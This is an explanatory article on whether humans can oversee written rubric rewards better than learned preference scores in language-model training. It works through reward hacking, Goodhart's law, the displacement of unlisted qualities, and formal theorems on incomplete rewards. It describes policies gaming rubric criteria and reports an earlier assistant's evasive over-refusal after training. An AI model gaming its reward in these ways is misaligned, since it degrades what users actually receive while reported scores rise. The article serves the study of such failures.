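# Written reward criteria versus learned preference scores: which can humans oversee?

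## Two ways to score a response in training

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Later stages, called post-training, turn that model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. No such check exists for most of what people ask of an assistant, such as medical advice or a condolence letter, so developers need a substitute for human judgment.

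Two methods of scoring responses are in wide use. The older one is a learned preference score. People, or a language model used in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same request. Developers then train a second model on many thousands of these choices to give any response a single number. The newer method uses a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that is often specific to one request. Another language model, the judge, determines which criteria a response meets, and the results are combined into a number.

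The difference matters for oversight because the people responsible for a model want to know what its training rewards and to change that when it is wrong. They can read and edit a rubric, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model. But people value more in a response than any rubric lists, and training may sacrifice whatever the rubric omits.

### How a reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that picks actions, and the *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and learns by trial and error when to turn on the heater. With a language model, the policy is the model, the situation is a prompt, and the action is usually the entire response.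 A response of several hundred words therefore typically receives a single number.

A training step starts with the policy writing several responses to the same prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, drew 16 per prompt. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average of its group, then adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average responses become more probable and below-average ones less so. Most training runs also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as:

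maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers add this penalty because the reward only approximates what they want. Lambert describes how, when the penalty is too weak, the policy can produce repeated text or fluent reasoning with badly wrong answers.

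The update uses only the number. If one response scores 0.75 and another 0.83, training favors the second, whatever the reasons for the gap. Training does not directly encourage or discourage a quality that has no effect on the reward, though that quality can still change as a side effect of other changes.

### The learned preference score

An annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Usually, this choice is the only judgment kept in the training data. Some annotation schemes also record how much better the preferred response is, but according to Lambert, common practice reduces this to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the strength of preference to fit the reward model for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

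To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference, however large, into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

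The scores themselves come from a *reward model*. Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the end of the text into a single number. They then fit it by minimizing, over all the annotated pairs, the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the chosen response already has the higher score and large when it has the lower one.

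Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.3. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick A about 69% of the time. If the annotator picked A, the loss is about 0.37, and fitting moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator picked B, the loss is about 1.17, and fitting moves the scores closer together, with a gradient a little more than twice as large. After fitting, the reward model no longer needs pairs. It takes a prompt and a single response and returns one number, which is the reward.

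The score of 2.1 has meaning only relative to other scores. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The probability of 0.69 also doesn't show why annotators preferred A. They may have liked it because it was correct, because it was warmer, or because it was longer, and the data would record the same choice in each case. Whatever mixture of reasons the data contained is now spread over the parameters of a neural network.

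### The rubric reward

A rubric attaches a set of criteria to a prompt. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues, criterion j has a weight w_j, and the judge returns c_j = 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and c_j = 0 if it does not. The reward is the normalized weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

If the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check by matching the final answer, the formula reduces to the kind of reward developers already use for mathematics.

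A rubric can also cover faults that a response should avoid. Gunjal and colleagues call these pitfalls and phrase them positively for training ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response receives the criterion's weight only if it avoids the fault.

In an invented example, someone who takes a prescribed blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has three positive criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a penalty of weight 2 that adds to the score when avoided. Response A gives the warning in plain language but suggests no alternative. Response B meets all the positive criteria but also tells the person to skip the blood thinner for a day.

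| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | yes | yes |
| Names another painkiller to ask a doctor about | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes |
| Avoids telling the reader to skip a prescribed drug | 2 | yes | no |
| Reward | 12 in all | 9/12 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Training on this rubric would push the policy toward B, the dangerous answer, because the table gives 3 points for naming another painkiller and the bad advice loses only 2. With a penalty weight of 6, the total becomes 16, so A earns 13/16 = 0.81 and B earns 10/16 = 0.63. Any penalty weight above 3 reverses the order, and a reviewer can work that out on paper before training starts.

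One rubric in the medical set of Gunjal and colleagues scores answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. Using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have weight 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has weight 4, and showing the calculation and using the patient's data have smaller weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers for roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with about 7.5 criteria per prompt on average. For summed scoring in the main training runs, the researchers replaced the individual weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

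It is easy to give a rubric item's weight the wrong sign. In a published sample rubric on the solubility of boric acid, one pitfall item requires that the answer not misapply a constant meant for ionic compounds, but its weight is −1. Applied literally, the formula would take a point away from an answer that avoids the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues describe using positive phrasing and positive weights in training, which prevents this as long as the wording and sign of every item agree.

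A judge can also apply a rubric without summing scores for each criterion. It receives the prompt, the response and the whole list of criteria, and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Plainer names are "whole-list scoring" and "summed scoring". Whole-list scoring produced their strongest policies overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights offer more control and are easier to interpret, but are brittle and difficult to tune.

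A particular reward is harder to understand when it comes from a whole-list judge. In the blood-thinner example, such a judge might give A a 7 and B an 8, but no arithmetic connects these ratings to the missing painkiller or to the bad advice. Calling the penalty "essential" instead of "optional" would probably lower B's rating, but the only way to learn by how much is to run the judge. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their whole-list judge to reply with only the rating, so there is no written explanation either.

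Even under summed scoring, the reward depends on more than the list of criteria, because a language model with its own errors and tendencies decides each yes or no. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a general definition with separate parts for producing the criteria, scoring a response on each one, and combining the scores into feedback for training. Reading the criteria doesn't show a person how the evaluator applies them or how the scores are combined.

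### From constitutions to prompt-specific rubrics

Written criteria were used in training language models before anyone used them directly as a reward. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote on the order of ten principles in ordinary English and had a language model use a principle to choose the less harmful of two responses. They then trained a preference model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness. The principles were public and short, but the reward in the reinforcement learning stage was still a learned preference score. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used written criteria more directly in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A grading model estimated the probability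 that each proposition was true. During training, they added a weighted sum of features built from these probabilities to an ordinary learned score. They chose this method partly because detail in the rules can be lost when the rules are used to train a preference model.

Both methods applied a fixed set of rules to many prompts. Rubrics for single prompts became prominent through evaluation. In HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. Wolfe, in the overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, finds it hard to credit any one paper with the idea, because instructions to judges grew more detailed over time. From 2025 on, Gunjal and colleagues, among others, turned such rubrics into rewards. Shan and Shao compare the older form, a constitution, to a prior distribution over what might matter in any response, and the newer prompt-specific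 rubric to that distribution updated on the prompt. By September 2026, Lambert described training on rubrics as established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

A reward can also combine a rubric with a learned score. Mu and colleagues use the sum of both, with weights fitted to ranked examples rather than set by hand.

### Legible, auditable, correctable

People praise written criteria as "transparent" and "interpretable", words that cover several properties. A reward is *legible* if a person can read and understand its content. The four criteria about ibuprofen and blood thinners are legible, and so are their weights.

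To be *auditable*, a reward must also let a person check what it rewards and trace a given score to its reasons. Response B's summed score of 0.83 can be traced as far as the judge's verdicts, which were three criteria met and one penalty incurred. A whole-list rating of 8 for the same response can't be traced this way, although the list is just as legible. A person can audit a learned preference score differently, by altering responses and observing how the score changes. Such experiments can reveal a great deal about what raises the score, but they don't let the person read the reasons directly from the reward.

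A reward is *correctable* if, once someone has found a fault, a specific change removes it with a predictable effect. Raising the penalty weight from 2 to 6 has a predictable effect on the scores of A and B, but only an experiment can show what the policy does after training on the new weights. With preference data, the usual repair is more data. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators who ranked responses to users talking about self-harm favored the ones that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The researchers note that fixing such a problem often means relabeling or collecting data again. It is hard to predict how else refitting will change the scores.

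### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and displacement

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by comparing the true reward function with the proxy used in training. The pair is *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. In the paper's example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Leaving something out therefore does not always make a proxy hackable. In this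 example, it depends on how much the omitted rooms are worth together, compared with the rooms that the proxy rewards.

That definition is strict because it requires only that some change could raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if training would never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition, measured against a base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's ordinary behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. In the paper's traffic example, the baseline is typical human driving. For a language model, the natural baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, so an experimenter can look for hacking by checking whether people got a worse assistant than they started with.

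*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once someone makes it a target. In training, the reward and the real quality often rise together at first, then the quality peaks and falls while the reward keeps climbing. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, the policy may still earn a high reward on new prompts, but the reward was an imperfect measure of quality from the start.

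With written lists, this problem takes the form of *displacement*, in which optimizing the listed qualities reduces unlisted ones. An *unlisted quality* is something people value in a response that no criterion in the rubric checks. In the blood-thinner example, a good pharmacist would ask whether the person had already taken a tablet, and might reassure someone who was plainly frightened, but the rubric checks for neither. Displacement would occur if, for instance, the policy learned to drop the question to make room for the name of another painkiller. To show displacement, an experimenter has to measure the unlisted quality before and after training, or compare the policy with one trained on a different reward. If the unlisted quality stays the same while the listed ones improve, it has not been displaced.

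Some reward hacking against a rubric doesn't depend on missing criteria. For example, a response may earn a yes on "uses plain language" by opening with a sentence that says the explanation will be simple. The criterion's wording is fine, but the judge applied it wrongly, and adding more criteria would not fix that.

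## The argument that written criteria help oversight

The argument for written criteria started as a complaint about preference data. Training from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, which developers often keep private. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 that publishing the labels would not help much, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize" their collective impact, whereas anyone can read ten principles. They added that developers of a general AI system can't avoid choosing the principles that govern it, even if they never write them down.

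Papers on rubrics repeatedly claim that written criteria help oversight, often with the same few adjectives. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a "transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling". *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) calls for "explicit, auditable principles" to guide the reward, with the whole evaluation policy in "editable text". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics as having criteria that are explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) comes closest to describing an overseer at work. It aims to let the people whose preferences a system serves "understand and audit model objectives", and inspect, edit or override the criteria and weights.

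### Five uses of a written list

The strongest form of the argument is that written criteria let an overseer read the objective before training, trace a score to a criterion, dispute a criterion with outside experts, change one criterion and predict the effect, and compare two versions of the criteria. A learned preference score has some substitute for each of these, though the substitute is usually slower.

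An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. If a written rubric had rewarded evasion, a reviewer could have read that line and removed it before training. With a learned score, a reviewer can read the annotators' instructions and a selection of the pairs they labeled. The instructions may be as easy to read as a rubric, but developers fit the reward model to the annotators' choices, which can depart from the instructions.

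Tracing a score is most useful when a response is partly right. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. A response to such a question can name the right objects and follow the requested format but draw one unsupported inference. The paper's judge returns a yes or no for each criterion and, in the main training run, the sentence in the response that supports its decision, so a developer can see which claim lowered the score. With a learned score, the developer has to delete the suspect inference and rescore the response to see whether the result changes.

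Experts can dispute a criterion without seeing any model output. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, compared its machine-written criteria with ones collected independently from software maintainers. On 21 items, its criteria covered 89% of what the maintainers had asked for, weighted by priority, and missed 11%. Experts can also review preference pairs, but an expert who reverses a label corrects one comparison without stating the rule behind the correction, so similar pairs still need expert review.

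Under summed scoring, the effect of changing a weight follows from a short formula. If W is the total weight, r the current reward, and c the judge's verdict on a criterion (1 or 0), then adding δ to that criterion's weight changes the reward by

δ · (c − r) / (W + δ)

In the blood-thinner example, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 6 means δ = 4 and W = 12. Response A, which avoided the fault, gains 4 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.06. Response B, which committed it, loses 4 × 0.83 / 16 = 0.21. The calculation reuses the judge's old verdicts, so a reviewer can run it over every stored response in seconds. With a learned score, developers have to refit the model before they know the effect.

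Bai and colleagues also wanted their method to make changes faster, since changing a principle requires no new human labels. But their principles are used to train a preference model, which then trains the policy, so each change still requires new machine labels and retraining the preference model. People can predict exactly how a change will affect the reward only when the criteria compute the reward directly.

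A reader can compare two versions of a written list of criteria and see exactly what changed. Jia and colleagues improved their general guidelines by having a model propose additions, deletions and changes, then keeping the versions that led to judgments matching people's most often on about 2,000 labeled pairs. They needed this preference data because a reader can't tell from the edits alone which version is better. Developers also use test pairs to compare learned scores, checking how often each reward model ranks a known good response above a known bad one.

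Results on preference data suggest that criteria can be readable without being less accurate. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) built criteria from only 70 preference pairs, and a small judge model using them ranked 80.91% of cases correctly on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A reward model of similar size, fitted to 26 million pairs, reached 78.20%. However, these tests rank fixed responses, while a policy in training writes new ones that exploit the reward's errors.

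### Reading at scale

The original argument concerned ten principles. Tian and colleagues have 352,938 criteria for 50,248 training examples, or about seven per example. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote all of them under one shared set of instructions. A person who spent thirty seconds on each criterion would need about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. A large company could pay for that. Tian and colleagues leave larger human-audited sets to future work and advise auditing the rubrics and the judge's decisions before using their method outside research.

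Even a person who read all 352,938 items couldn't summarize their combined effect, which is the same objection Bai and colleagues raised against preference labels. The ten principles were easy to oversee because there were only ten. A large set of prompt-specific rubrics lacks that advantage, but it has the smaller advantage that a person can read any single rubric in a few minutes and understand what it rewards on that prompt.

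That makes sampling possible, and sampling works well for common faults. If a fault affects one criterion in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. One model wrote the whole set from the same instructions, so a systematic mistake would probably recur often enough to appear in a sample, and a reviewer who found one case could search the text for others. If a fault affects one criterion in 10,000, or about 35 in the set, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing an example, and reaching 95% would take nearly 30,000 criteria. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes the fault on sight. To find omissions, a reviewer also has to sample whole rubrics with their prompts, because a missing criterion can't appear in a sample of criteria.

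Another answer is to write fewer rubrics and have people read all of them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a training set of 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. One expert drafted each task and its rubric, a second reviewed it independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The median prompt has 19 criteria, so at least two people read each of roughly 20,000 criteria. The researchers' employer, Surge AI, sells expert-written data and has an interest in the conclusion that expert rubrics are worth the expense.

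Jia and colleagues instead give the overseer one document to read. Their "meta-rubric" contains general principles, rules for weighting and a list of failures that no response may contain. During training, a language model compares two responses, notes how they differ and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and ordinary code averages the scores. The meta-rubric is short enough to study, but the criteria that determine the reward are written only during training. A developer can read them in the logs afterwards to trace a score, but can't use them to approve the objective in advance.

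### Whether people find the faults

Researchers who call their rubrics legible rarely test this on readers. Masters and colleagues asked whether their rubrics were "compact, legible, and auditable by practitioners". In their system, a manager model questions a stakeholder about a task and then writes a rubric to guide a worker model. They measured the number of criteria, the length of each criterion and how weight was spread across three groups (basic checks, verification and quality). The rubrics had about 12 criteria of 17 to 18 tokens each, nearly the same as rubrics written by expert annotators. They then compared some examples and concluded "on inspection" that the criteria were transparent, auditable and faithful to human intent.

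Those measurements describe the text but don't show whether a practitioner would understand a criterion correctly or notice a bad one. A short criterion can be worse than a long one. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration", which led the judge to mark a poem down for the words "his heart". The repaired criterion specified poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and was several times longer, so a token count would favor the faulty version. Masters and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in their method prevents the manager from learning criteria that correlate with good work but don't make it good. Such a criterion could be perfectly clear.

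No published study appears to have scored people on the faults they found when auditing rubrics. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, comes close. Two auditors per sampled task judged whether the rubric matched the intended skill, covered the main conditions for success and relied on evidence the grader could see. They found few problems, which could mean that the rubrics were sound or that the auditors missed faults. Only planting faults in the rubrics beforehand would show which.

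*RubricBench* (2026) did measure people's accuracy, but on a different task. Two annotators used rubrics to choose the better of two responses for 100 items. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with machine-written ones, though both kinds were readable. Guessing would give 50%. Because the annotators had to follow the rubrics, the experiment shows how much a poor rubric can mislead people, but not whether they would have rejected it if asked.

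The closest scored test of auditing comes from robotics. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people written specifications for a team in a simplified game of capture the flag. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. The specifications used a formal logic of time and position and appeared as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants earned money for correct answers.

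Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving everything would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. They did not do significantly better with the English version than with the formulas. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that such specifications are interpretable to humans, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

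Rubric criteria are much easier to read than temporal logic, and a doctor checking a medical rubric knows the subject better than these participants knew the game, so we shouldn't apply the 45% figure to rubrics. The pattern of errors is more worrying, because the participants leaned toward approval, and an auditor of a reward also has to notice what a specification would let through.

### What a reader of the criteria can still miss

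A rubric can look sound and still reward the wrong thing because of what a criterion means, how the judge applies it, how the scores are combined, or what the rubric leaves out.

In another example from Mehta and colleagues, a user asks for help with Spanish but can already read an economics article in the language and summarize it with ease. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several model responses first, restate what the user wants and why, and write the criteria to match that restatement. They also split criteria only as far as each one remains meaningful by itself. In an invented example, a rubric that gives separate points for a dose's number, unit and interval would award two thirds of the credit to a dose that is dangerous because one of the three is wrong. Mehta and colleagues have not measured the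 effect of each rule separately, so the rules are practitioners' advice with plausible reasons behind it.

The judge may apply a criterion without checking what it describes. In Tian and colleagues' image experiments, a criterion can concern the height of a bar in a chart, but the judge receives only the response and the criterion's text. If Gemini misread the chart when writing the criterion, the judge will mark correct answers wrong, and someone reading the criterion without the image won't notice the error. The judge may also apply softer criteria differently than a person would. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most disagreements between an AI judge and the researchers who checked it by hand concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity.

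Mehta and colleagues test whether the judge understands each criterion before using it. The person who wrote the criterion grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. Mehta and colleagues also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the judge compares the response with it instead of relying on memory. The tests catch misunderstandings only on the responses the writer thought to try, and a policy in training will produce many others.

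The rules for combining verdicts into a reward are often harder to find than the criteria. The main reward equation of Tian and colleagues blends the rubric score with credit for the final answer, but it omits two rules. A confirmed violation of a pitfall criterion cancels both kinds of credit, and training adds a reward for correct format. Someone with only the criteria and the equation would predict the wrong reward for any response with a confirmed pitfall violation. Mehta and colleagues weight all criteria equally in their instruction-following runs, so a response that meets 28 of 30 earns 0.93 whether the two failures are trivial or dangerous.

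A criterion can also have no effect on training. In the main training method of Tian and colleagues, a criterion contributes nothing to the update if every response to a prompt gets the same verdict on it. This is harmless when the policy always satisfies the criterion, because the criterion starts to count as soon as some responses fail. But if the policy never satisfies it, even a criterion marked "essential" has no effect, and an overseer could find this out only from the training logs. Mehta and colleagues try to avoid this problem by adjusting each task until strong models sometimes succeed.

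A list of criteria can leave something out, and the gap may go unnoticed until someone compares actual responses. The running example in *RubricCraft* (2026) is a spreadsheet task that calls for totals in a new column. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed values, which will be wrong as soon as the data change. The two attempts tie because both show the right totals today and no criterion checks whether the totals will update. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports a more serious case on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. A machine-written rubric gave more credit to an unsupported inference than to a response that kept to the evidence. The paper describes rubric rewards as "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted", but warns that a rubric can fail in the same way as a learned score.

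Defenders of rubrics reasonably reply that a missing criterion is easier to find than a weight hidden in a learned score. Someone who thinks to ask whether the reward values live formulas can read the spreadsheet rubric and see whether any criterion covers them. Answering the same question about a learned score takes an experiment with matched pairs of spreadsheets, and the result may not hold for other tasks. The reply is strongest when each criterion is scored separately and the scores are summed, because a judge that gives one overall score for the whole list can reward qualities that aren't on it.

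A rubric gives weight to a quality only if a person or a model has thought to write it down. Annotators who compare whole responses may react to a quality that nobody has named, and a reward model fitted to their choices could give it some weight. The two rewards therefore fail differently when overseers overlook a quality, and how much of it a learned score captures is an empirical question.

Adding criteria to fill a gap can also create new grading errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) introduced criteria for errors that existing medical rubrics could miss, and the grader then frequently caught several of them, including fabricated evidence and wrong treatments. The researchers then replaced the fabricated studies in ten answers with real ones published before 2024, but the grader still marked eight of the ten as containing fabricated evidence.

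## Formal models of an incomplete list, and a field test on doctors

A rubric works like a contract that pays for some things and leaves out the rest. Economists and legal scholars have studied such contracts for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this research to the rewards that AI developers design. A complete contract would fix an agent's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance, because thinking and drafting take effort, and because a court can't verify everything that matters. People also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to know more later. Rubric writers leave things out for similar reasons. They may not think of a quality, may decide that it isn't worth another line, or may omit one, such as warmth, because the judge can't grade it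 reliably.

Incomplete contracts often work anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that pays per box. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, because she knows that others would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries would knock the vase over. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms. A language model probably learns many of them from human writing before anyone trains it on a rubric, but it is unclear how many it would still follow after training that rewards only the written terms.

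### What full optimization does to unlisted qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people value. People's utility and a cost function are both continuous and rise with every attribute. The cost function limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those J. An optimizer moves through the possible states until the reward is as high as it can get. The model assumes nothing else about the optimizer's route.

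By Theorem 1, if the optimizer settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the reward, so the optimizer would not have settled on that state.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the starting levels are 1, 1, 7 and 7. The squares then add up to 100, and utility is 16. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are at 5.

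Now reward only the sum of revenue and engagement. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing this incomplete reward helps at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. The last step has the worst trade-off, losing two points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of reward. Theorem 1 covers only the end of the process, and an optimizer that stopped earlier, at a reward of 13, would leave utility at 18.6, well above the start. Developers who penalize a policy for drifting from its starting model, or who end training early, are trying to stop before the stage shown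 in the bottom row.

The theorem also doesn't imply that people end up worse off than they began. If the reward included every attribute except well-being, the optimizer would finish with 5.77 of each of the other three, for a utility of 17.3, which is below the best possible 20 but above the starting 16. If the system started with 2 of everything, it would have unused resources and a utility of 8, so even the two-attribute reward would raise utility to 14.1.

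Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. For any utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete reward can do unlimited damage, meaning that for any u, full optimization brings utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

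The main half of the proof uses the same kind of swap as before. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest reward among those with utility of at least u. Lowering an unmentioned attribute in that state frees resources to raise a mentioned one, which produces a state with a higher reward than any of those states. An optimizer seeking the highest reward must therefore move to a state with utility below u. For the other half, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if compactness fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete reward and a route along which utility keeps returning to u or above, however far optimization goes.

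Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the damage is unlimited. The sum-of-squares example can't show this, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the reward is x alone. If y can't go below zero, the optimizer ends at x = 4.25 and a utility of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x rises by less than 0.1 and utility falls to −5.7. If y can fall to −100, utility falls to −95.7. The optimizer lowers y as far as it can because doing so slightly raises x, and the loss in y doesn't affect the reward.

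Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, the damage depends on low floors, and real floors may be high enough to prevent it. In Neth's example with a floor of zero, an optimizer that starts from x = y = 2 raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete rewards can plainly do harm under such functions too. Both objections matter for language models. There is a limit to how cold a condolence letter can be, so for single responses, unlimited loss seems less relevant than the simpler question of whether training leaves people with a worse assistant.

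Neth's replacement condition, called Actual Balance, addresses that question more directly. It holds when an attribute the reward omits starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimization eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In the four-attribute case, the best state without any well-being is worth 17.3. A starting state of 4, 4, 5 and 5 is worth 18, so it meets the condition, and fully optimizing any reward that omits well-being will eventually make things worse. The original starting state, worth 16, doesn't meet the condition, and the result there depends on what else the reward omits. A missing criterion can therefore do more harm to a well-rounded model than to one that was poor to begin with.

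### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. Both keep the compactness condition and also assume smooth functions, with concave utility and convex cost, which roughly means diminishing returns and rising marginal costs.

One remedy is to let the objective refer to the full state and require the optimizer to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. If the reward also values the mentioned attributes exactly as people would with the others frozen, every gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. But it is hard to get an optimizer to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. The remedy would also achieve nothing in the worked case. Diversity and well-being at 7 each use 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement at 1 each use the other two, so the reward cannot rise. The penalty for drifting from the starting model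 is similar to this remedy but cruder, because it discourages changes whether or not anyone would mind them.

The other remedy is to update the reward over time. Frequent updates aren't enough if the optimizer may waste resources, because it could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone intervened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for raising the reward. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the reward mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small gains in the reward also raise utility. The overseer has to revise the reward before the optimizer moves too far, so the guarantee also depends on a limit to the optimizer's speed.

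At the start of the worked case, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding the first two is right at that point. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the same reward starts to do harm. An overseer who stops optimizing there gets the maximum utility of 20, while one who continues ends up with 14.1. In general, combining the two remedies does better. Utility converges to its maximum if the reward always includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the optimizer holds the rest fixed.

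Neth objects that an overseer can't know the sensitivities without measuring every attribute and utility itself, and people use incomplete rewards because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things seem to be getting worse, then trying to construct a better reward. The overseer then only has to know whether utility is rising or falling. For someone supervising a rubric, writing a new line is easier than discovering that one is needed. Evidence of the need has to come from outside the rubric, since the rubric score may keep rising even while utility falls.

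### How much effort an unlisted quality keeps

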